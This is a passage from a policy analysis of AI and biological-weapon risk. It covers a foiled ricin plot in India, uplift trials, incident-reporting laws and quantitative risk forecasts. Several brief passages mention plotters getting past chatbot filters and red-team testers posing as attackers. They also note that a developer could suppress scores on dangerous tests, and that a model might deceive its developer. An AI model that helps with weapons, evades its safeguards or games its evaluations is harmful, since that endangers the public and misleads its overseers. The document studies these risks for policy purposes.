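Published accounts disagree about what the police seized. ORF's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* (2026), from an Indian think tank, also reports the four litres of oil, along with about three kilograms of castor pulp and some equipment found at the doctor's home. ThePrint's *Gujarat ATS bust ‘ricin terror plot’* reports that police recovered four kilograms of castor-bean mash. The difference matters because castor oil is an ordinary household product and would be much weaker evidence of a plot on its own. The accounts also disagree about when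 the arrests took place. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a security company's assessment, dates them to 8 and 9 November, while the *New York Times* puts the doctor's arrest in August.

It's also unclear whether he made any ricin. An official told ThePrint that the doctor had started but not finished, although "their process seemed to be perfect". The police sent samples to be tested for purity. India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) took over the case in January 2026 and charged all three men in May. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) describes an alleged plan for mass poisoning in public places. According to Hyderabad News Hunt (2026), the agency alleged that he had prepared ricin at home. No public account appears to give the test results, which could settle the question, or report a verdict.

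Without those results, estimates of the possible harm are largely guesswork. Gangadhar Sai K (2026), in *Decoding The Foiled Ricin Plot*, calculates that the material could in theory have affected 14,000 to 25,000 people if the doctor had extracted and spread the ricin perfectly, then lowers the figure to a few thousand at most. The article also wrongly states that the illness can spread from person to person, which is a reason to treat its other claims with caution.

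*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's finding that more than 40 ricin plots and incidents have occurred worldwide since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties. With no such outcome in 40 cases, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of about 7.5% on the chance that any one case causes mass casualties. Few other records of biological plots allow even a rough limit of this kind. The limit applies to poisonings, though, and would no longer hold if AI helped plotters avoid the crude methods that made earlier attempts fail.

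### Did AI play a part?

The lead investigator told the *New York Times* that the doctor had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches to seek advice on his preparations. Alexe cites Indago's assessment that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and suppliers.

That doesn't establish that AI gave him uplift. OpenAI said he had sought information already available online, but it based this on public reports, so its statement doesn't show what was in his account. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* reports that police also found detailed instructions from Pakistan in the suspects' phone chats. The doctor seems to have had medical training and human instructors as well as a search engine and a chatbot. We don't know whether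 any one of these would have been enough, or even all of them together.

Ricin plots were also common before chatbots. Gangadhar Sai K lists ten earlier ricin incidents, eight from before ChatGPT existed. The other two were the 2023 arrest of a teenager in Norway and the discovery that the man who carried out the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England, had links to ricin production. The article doesn't mention AI in either case.

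Police have also documented AI use in attacks with other weapons. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports on the charge sheet for the November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort (which it misdates to 2024). The NIA alleges that one of the accused used ChatGPT to research explosive devices and tested devices in a forest. ThePrint's source said police had found nothing to connect the bombing with the ricin case.

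Pearl describes a report that members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and then used them in an attack. They seem to have succeeded after getting the advice, but Pearl points out that a good book on the subject would probably have helped too.

More cases like these will appear even if AI makes no difference to what plotters can do. START's database records an average of nearly four biological events a year. If half of all plotters used chatbots, as many other people do, police would find about two "AI-assisted" biological plots a year even if plots became no more common or likely to succeed. A rise in the total number of plots would be informative, as would evidence that plotters who used AI got further than similar plotters who didn't.

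### Why chat logs do not settle causation

Working out how much the model helped the doctor requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A complete, timestamped chat log would record his questions and the model's answers, but not what he already knew, what his handler had told him, whether he followed the advice, or how long he would have taken to find the same information elsewhere.

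Randomised trials can help estimate how often AI makes the difference, though not in which cases. If AI makes success R times as likely, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successful AI users who needed it is:

1 − 1/R

The Active Site trial's overall estimate of R is 1.42, which implies that about 30% of the novices who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. At the top of the estimate's range, 2.62, that share rises to 62%. At the bottom, AI makes success less likely, so there is no sign that anyone needed it.

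These percentages come from harmless tasks, and the doctor wasn't much like the participants. Even if the percentages applied exactly, an investigator looking at ten successful novices would expect about three to have needed AI, but couldn't tell which ones from the results alone.

Details in a chat log can help show whether the chatbot contributed. If someone had been stuck on a problem for months, a chatbot identified the cause, and the next attempt worked, that would be fairly strong evidence that the chatbot helped. If the person had asked only general questions after receiving a working plan from someone else, the evidence would be weak. Investigators could judge this better by combining the chat log with search history, notebooks, purchases and messages to accomplices. They should also record what the person had achieved before and after using AI.

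Arrests can also help measure how much the companies miss. For each arrested plotter who had used a chatbot, the police could ask whether the company had flagged the account before the arrest. If companies had flagged two out of five such accounts, the estimated detection probability would be 40%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 5% to 85%. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI or Google had noticed the Gujarat doctor before his arrest.

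### What the reporting laws would capture

New laws require AI companies to report certain incidents, but they mostly apply once someone has been hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
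- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Help with a biological weapon would normally fall under the second kind, which requires actual harm. The law also uses "catastrophic" only for risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The police stopped the Gujarat plot before it caused harm, so it wouldn't have qualified even if a chatbot had supplied the whole plan. Anthropic's five cases and those of the hundreds of ChatGPT users wouldn't have qualified either. The only kind of incident that doesn't require harm involves a model deceiving its developer, which didn't happen in any of these cases.

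New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53 by covering certain events, such as a critical failure of a developer's safeguards, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. That might have included a case where a plotter got past the filters and obtained real help with a weapon, even if the plot failed. But the governor signed the bill after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, so the final law probably doesn't cover most biological near misses either.

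Companies sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, or certain other kinds of damage. One death is enough, so a single AI-assisted poisoning could count, though it would not under California's law. However, the company would need some reason to think that its model had contributed, so attribution is again a problem.

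A plot with no victims is not a serious incident under the Act. Under the code, however, a near miss can be a reason for a company to update the risk report it gives the EU's AI Office. The regulator might learn of a sufficiently alarming plot that way, but this wouldn't produce a count that researchers could use.

A near-miss rule could follow the nuclear example and require companies to report failures that hurt nobody. An AI company would report each case in which a human reviewer concluded that a user was probably seeking a biological weapon. It would name the model and state how far the user seemed to have got, whether the safeguards held, and whether it had told the police. A regulator could then publish yearly totals.

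The threshold would have to be high enough to leave out students, novelists and researchers. For less serious signals, Alexe suggests that companies record events, such as a cluster of questions about toxins, without storing users' identities, and track trends in the combined data. That would protect privacy better than sending every suspicious conversation to the police, but it would make it harder to find out what users intended.

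Mandatory reports could also discourage companies from looking for misuse, because a company that reviews its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that hardly checks, and may look more dangerous as a result. Regulators could reduce this incentive by running test accounts, much as NIST plans to use test orders for DNA, and publishing each company's detection rate beside its number of cases. Readers could then see that a company with a high count was catching most test accounts, and would have little reason to be reassured by a low count from a company that missed them.

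## Forecasts, risk models and the joining of partial signals

Trials, flagged DNA orders, chat records and arrests each provide evidence about part of the risk, but none gives the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A government needs at least a rough figure for that probability to decide how much to spend on prevention. Someone therefore has to estimate what nobody has measured, usually by asking experts.

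Nuclear engineers also use expert estimates when they lack data, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the practice to AI. Experts estimate how each level of AI capability would change each step of an attack, because nobody can calculate the risk directly from a model's test scores. They look into the question, discuss it, and each give a best guess with a confidence interval. An organiser then combines the estimates. The same experts estimate every step, because the answer for one step often depends on the answers for others.

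It's hard to know how good such estimates are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants thought specialists gave the most valid estimates but were scarce. They discussed using general forecasters instead, or language models that simulate experts. Nobody has found a way to check the results against real events. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other, so it's unclear what a simulated expert should match.

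### A formula with six parameters

Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1.0% a year come from the most detailed public attempt to turn a test result into a risk. It covers one threat: up to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and release it to cause an epidemic. The formula multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

Leaving out the last number gives the yearly probability of an epidemic. The table shows what each letter stands for and how Righetti rated the evidence.

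| Parameter | Main sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: people with the education and money to try | Statistics on degrees and wealth | High |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert estimates and a survey | Low |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | Past plots and other crimes | Medium |
| R: share who would try in a given year | Comparisons with other rare violence | Low |
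| E: chance that a release starts an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Low |
| D: deaths if it does | Natural pandemics | High |

The evidence is best for the first and last parameters, which AI would affect least. AI would mainly change the middle parameters, whose estimates depend most on judgement.

Any estimate of how many people would try depends heavily on judgement. Righetti got a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past plotters who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could have made one. Plots against American presidents, used as a comparison with other rare violence, gave a rate about ten times as high. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, though some respondents had probably misread the question, and Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The public record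 contains about one ricin incident every three years in the United States this century, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to make it.

The next table gives the central values for three groups of people. Where there are two figures, the second assumes both that a trial finds AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a flu virus within three months, and that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

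| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

Adding up the last row and multiplying by a 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic gives an annual epidemic risk of about 0.16% without the AI capabilities and 1.1% with them. The published figures come from simulations in which Righetti drew each parameter from a range of plausible values. Their 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% without the capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them.

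A laboratory trial, even a perfect one, would directly measure only one of the changes in this table, the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates. That change alone would bring the yearly probability to about 0.47% and account for about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that twice as many people without a biology PhD would try.

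The absolute figures are also less reliable than the ratio between them. If the estimates of how many people would try are all ten times too high, both probabilities are ten times too high, but AI still makes an epidemic seven times as likely. A government can therefore learn more from this formula about whether AI increases the risk than about how large the risk is.

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of an attack can mislead if success at one step affects the chance of success at another. Righetti gives the example of a procedure with 14 steps and a 3% chance of error at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the procedure without error is 0.97¹⁴, or about 65%. But someone who has got ten steps right is probably careful, so the true chance is higher. Likewise, people who can make a virus are probably better than average at overcoming other obstacles.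 AI complicates this by helping less able people get through the laboratory stage. Righetti assumed that this effect roughly cancels out AI's help with planning, which is why the 26% in the table doesn't change.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without the AI capabilities (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with them (0.1% to 3.3%). The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures and reasoning, which may have influenced them, so their apparent agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed widely with each other, and in several cases one reviewer's whole range for a parameter lay above another's.

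### Asking for the probability directly

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a larger survey, whose participants did not see Righetti's estimates. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached various capabilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. These figures aren't directly comparable with Righetti's, because the survey's threshold for deaths is ten times as high and it also counts epidemics caused by states and large groups.

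With SecureBio's help, the researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best team. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the study's full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Active Site trial, months after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Most of the difference may come from what the first group imagined. Someone who thinks an AI model won't pass a test until the 2030s may picture a much more powerful system passing it, in a world that has changed in other ways too. The same result seems less alarming when an ordinary chatbot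 achieves it in 2025. The 1.5% is therefore hard to use as a forecast now that its condition has been met.

In the first survey, the general forecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The two groups differed more when predicting the Active Site trial. The median superforecaster expected 8% of the internet group and 16% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, while the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the virologists were further off, although they knew the work best. The sample included only 17 virologists and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasters are better in general.

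Experts thus expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, but overestimated how much such models would help novices in a laboratory. These errors partly offset each other, so an estimate of the overall risk could be about right even if much of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

Learning the trial's result changed the risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked about hypothetical future trials. For a trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finished, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. This is a fairly weak response to a fivefold gain, but it makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is only one of several barriers.

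The second set of estimates also covered a narrower range, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so the narrowing isn't evidence that the estimates were more accurate.

Nobody will be able to score the main forecast usefully. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be only 1.012 times as likely under the 0.3% estimate as under the 1.5% one (0.997/0.985). Telling Righetti's two figures apart would take about 350 quiet years, and telling these two apart isn't much easier. Researchers can score predictions about trials, but people who predict trials accurately may not be as accurate about epidemics. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site result gave a median risk of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's, and disagreed widely among themselves.

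The respondents made one forecast that someone could check soon. After learning the 2025 result, they expected about 7% of the AI group to finish if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A result of 25% would show that they had again underestimated how quickly AI was improving.

### Correlates of uplift

These estimates would be easier to trust if a test score revealed more about what people can do with an AI model. SecureBio's proposal for "correlates of uplift" borrows from vaccine research. Instead of waiting to see who falls ill, vaccine researchers can measure something in the blood that earlier trials linked to protection. The equivalent for AI would work like this:

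1. During a trial, researchers record what participants asked the AI model, what it answered, and how each laboratory step turned out.
2. They look for steps where its advice caused a mistake or prevented one.
3. They find or write test questions about the same problems, and check that the answers match what happened in the trial.
4. They give the test to each new AI model and predict how much it would help people.
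5. Every so often, they run another trial to see whether the predictions hold.

Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they traced failures in the Active Site trial to bad advice and checked whether newer models still gave it. Nobody has yet published a new trial testing whether better advice leads to more successes. Righetti argues in the post for METR that regular trials should mainly validate the cheaper tests, which companies can run in the days or weeks before a release.

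One difficulty is that trials measure the final outcome too imprecisely. Active Site's estimate of the difference in completion rates has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way. A comparison of the gains in two such trials would have a margin of about 11 points, so it could easily miss the effect of a new AI model that helped an additional 8% of people to finish. Researchers see more successes and failures on individual steps, so correlates are probably easier to find there. But someone who gets every step right in separate tests may still fail to carry out the whole project.

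Even a good correlate could stop working, for several reasons:

- A company might train its AI model on similar questions, which would raise the score without making the model more helpful. SecureBio warns that a company could also do the opposite, and suppress the score on a dangerous test while the underlying capability grows.
- People may get more out of the same AI model later. METR's post notes that participants can be slow to learn how to use AI, and that outsiders may need months to build useful tools around a new model.
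- The control group may start using AI too, because ordinary search engines increasingly include it. The measured gain would then shrink even if AI were helping as much as before.
- Usefulness may jump once a model becomes good enough, so a trend from earlier models would predict too little.
- The test may saturate. Researchers can deal with this by introducing a harder one early and running both on the same models, so that they can link the two scales.

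A test's predictions also depend on which trial it is calibrated against. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on computer-based tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no significant gain from AI in the laboratory. A test calibrated against the first study would have predicted far too large a gain in the second. A test calibrated on novices also may not predict results for trained scientists well.

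If all this worked, it would replace some of the guesswork in one of Righetti's parameters, the share of people who could make a virus, but it wouldn't help estimate how many people want to make one.

### When two signals count as one

Analysts can use odds to combine partial signals. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has sharply increased the number of serious attempts, which is odds of 1 to 9. A signal that is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

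Suppose there are two signals of that strength, a rise in suspicious DNA orders and a rise in banned chatbot accounts. Their combined strength depends on how they are related.

| Relationship between the signals | Odds after both | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1 | 50% |
| The second partly repeats the first | 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 = 1/2 | 33% |
| The second only repeats the first | 1/9 × 3 × 1 = 1/3 | 25% |
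| Both are due to better monitoring | 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/9 | 10% |

The two signals are fully independent only if, once we know whether attempts have increased, seeing one doesn't help us predict the other. If DNA providers report customers to the police, who pass the names to AI companies, which then ban the accounts, both rises count the same people. If a new law makes both industries search harder, and that fully explains both rises, neither is evidence of more attempts and the probability stays at 10%.

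Analysts can't tell from the size of the rise which of these explanations is right. They could instead track something that better monitoring would increase but AI misuse would not, such as DNA orders flagged for missing export papers. If those flagged orders rose just as fast, better monitoring would be the more likely explanation. Analysts could also match cases across the two datasets to see how many people appear in both.

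Choosing which signals to report can cause the same kind of error. If analysts follow ten independent signals, and each has a 10% chance per year of rising sharply for no important reason, there is a 26% chance that at least two will do so in a given year. Reporting only the signals that rose would leave readers too alarmed, and omitting them would leave readers too reassured.

Forecasts also overlap. Righetti used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as one of several inputs. The five superforecasters who reviewed the results had answered that survey, and the institute recommended them based on their answers. All these people also relied on much the same small literature. Their estimates of the risk without advanced AI capabilities, between 0.1% and 0.3% a year, are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

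### When protection works

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI, about nine-tenths of it by their median estimates. They originally put the annual risk at 0.3%, and raised it to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading AI models were not available to download and were protected against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if major economies made DNA providers screen their customers and orders.

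Those conditions aren't met in late 2026. People can already download models that beat expert virologists on the virology test, and the new American screening policy doesn't cover buyers without federal research money. So the 0.4% is an estimate of what governments and companies could achieve, and the current safeguards may reduce the risk much less.

If they did achieve it, however, the yearly risk would be 0.4%, compared with 0.3% if AI had never been dangerous. It would take about 3,000 years to tell those two figures apart if the only evidence were quiet years. Effective protection prevents the events that would prove it was needed, so a critic could look at the quiet record and conclude that the companies had wasted their money.

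Vaccines have a similar problem, because people may stop fearing a disease once vaccination has made it rare. But health agencies can compare places with high and low vaccination rates, and they see outbreaks when vaccination falls. It would be unethical to create a similar comparison for AI by removing a model's safeguards for half its users to see whether more of them attempt a biological attack.

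Researchers can still break the question into parts they can measure. A trial of a model without safeguards, like Active Site's, shows how much the model could help. Testers who pose as attackers can estimate how often safeguards would block that help. For example, if the unprotected model raised the completion rate by 20 percentage points and the safeguards stopped 90% of determined testers, about 2 points of the gain might remain. This estimate is rough, because real attackers may be more persistent than testers, and the people who get past the safeguards may be the most skilled in the laboratory.

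Forecasters need to be just as clear about the conditions their forecasts assume. Righetti's 1.0% forecast assumes no new safeguards because it is meant to help decide whether to add them. If a company responds by adding safeguards, the forecast no longer applies, and a low number of attacks wouldn't show that it was wrong.

A company that waits for a trial to prove the danger may also act too late, since filters take months to develop. METR's post therefore separates the decision to start building safeguards from the decision to rely on them. Starting early gives a company time to fix weak points and make the filters block fewer legitimate questions.

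### A test fixed in advance

A developer could make its evaluation easier to check by publishing its predictions before anyone has the results. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they set their criteria before judging whether Amazon's model gave material uplift. By one measure, the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions for all four kinds of weapon, but only the radiological results met the full standard. Without criteria set beforehand, readers could have picked whichever finding matched their existing level of concern. Gupta and colleagues also separated early warning signs from confirmed findings, a distinction that would be just as useful for DNA flags and banned accounts.

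Suppose a developer concludes from its evaluation that a new AI model would greatly help novices and draw many more people into trying. It could publish predictions like these, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Expected if the evaluation is right | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial without safeguards | 15 percentage points more novices finish with AI | The trial rules out a gain that large |
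| Confirmed malicious DNA orders from untrained people | A rise from one a year to about ten | Three or fewer in the first year |
| Detected misuse | Novices get further than they did with older models | They get stuck at the same steps as before |

The trial is the strongest of the three tests. If 7% of people finish without AI and 22% with it, a trial with 150 people in each group would have about a 96% chance of detecting the difference. If AI made no difference, the same trial would usually rule out a gain of more than about 6 percentage points. The developer should state these figures beforehand, because SecureBio warns that people may take a null result to mean "no risk" when the study could not have detected one.

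The prediction about DNA orders assumes that AI would prompt 40 additional attempts a year and that a little over a fifth of them would appear as confirmed orders in a pooled dataset. If the expected number of confirmed orders were about ten, there would be only a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer. Comparing expected and observed orders would work only if providers kept the same screening rules throughout and investigators followed up every serious flag. The developer would also have to allow for its safeguards, which might deter some attempts.

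A more moderate prediction would take longer to test using DNA orders. Righetti's figures imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without the AI capabilities and 5.2 with them, if people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. The same dataset would include about one confirmed attempt every two years without those capabilities and one a year with them. If AI had no effect, it would take about 17 years on average to collect 20-to-1 evidence that attempts had not doubled. In Righetti's estimates, most of AI's effect comes from making attempts more likely to succeed, which can be measured in a trial but not by counting orders.

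For detected misuse, specialists would read conversations with old and new AI models, without knowing which model was involved, and judge how far each person got. The company would have to make the comparison before its filters blocked the conversation, or use test accounts for the later stages. Arrests could supplement this, but there would be too few for a difference to be more than suggestive.

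The developer should also list events that would not count as evidence either way, such as a year without an attack or the arrest of a plotter who had merely used a chatbot. A company that reports a reassuring evaluation should make predictions too. If it says its AI model gives novices no material help and a trial then finds a gain of 15 points, the evaluation was wrong, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

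### Acting before the evidence is in

Nobody has run a test like this yet, so companies and governments are acting on unvalidated evaluations. People disagree about whether they should.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that popular fears went further than the science supported. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. One had no comparison group using the internet. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, from Anthropic, reported minor uplift without giving full details. They added that planning comes early in an attack, and that no study had connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

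They wanted researchers to study the whole path to an attack and give more attention to AI built specifically for biology. They also wanted policymakers to support better threat models and more rigorous tests before relying on the existing ones or making them compulsory.

Some of that work now exists. Righetti's formula covers the later stages, and Active Site ran a large controlled laboratory trial. The AI models are also far stronger than those of 2024, so the conclusion about immediate risk is out of date. Even in 2024, that conclusion relied partly on small studies that could have missed a real effect. But the objection to the tests still applies, because nobody can yet say how much a given score changes the risk.

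SecureBio replies that waiting also carries risk, because wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model could lead to mass deaths, while a false alarm would do much less harm. Drug regulators can demand strong evidence because the harm from one mistake is limited. For AI and biology, large trials are slow, and the only better evidence would be an attack or a near miss. Anthropic acted on a similar basis when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

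Righetti values the increase in risk at about 12,000 expected deaths or $100 billion a year. By rough arithmetic, someone who gives this estimate only a 10% chance of being right should still expect a loss of $10 billion a year from doing nothing. Safeguards that removed nine-tenths of the added risk would then be worth about $9 billion a year, which could justify substantial spending on filtering.

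But this arithmetic uses the same uncertain estimates that Peppin and colleagues would question. It could also justify almost any precaution, because anyone can multiply a small probability by a large enough loss. False alarms also do harm. Filters block legitimate researchers, some of whom may be working on vaccines, and a ban on downloadable models would affect many people who have nothing to do with biology.

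Decisions that are harder to reverse should therefore require more evidence. A plausible danger is enough to justify a filter, because a company can loosen it within days if a trial shows that it was unnecessary. A law that permanently restricts a class of AI models needs a stronger case. Releasing a model for download is also irreversible, but in that case the evidence needs to show that the model is safe rather than that it is dangerous.

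Another weakness of the argument from the harm of a missed danger is that the strongest models no longer score low enough to be cleared. If a company would now keep its safeguards whatever the tests found, the tests can't inform that decision, though they might still help it decide how strong the safeguards should be. The company could fix this by saying in advance what evidence would change its decision. For example, it might promise to relax the restrictions aimed at novices if two trials of current AI models, with 150 people in each group, together ruled out a gain of more than 5 percentage points.
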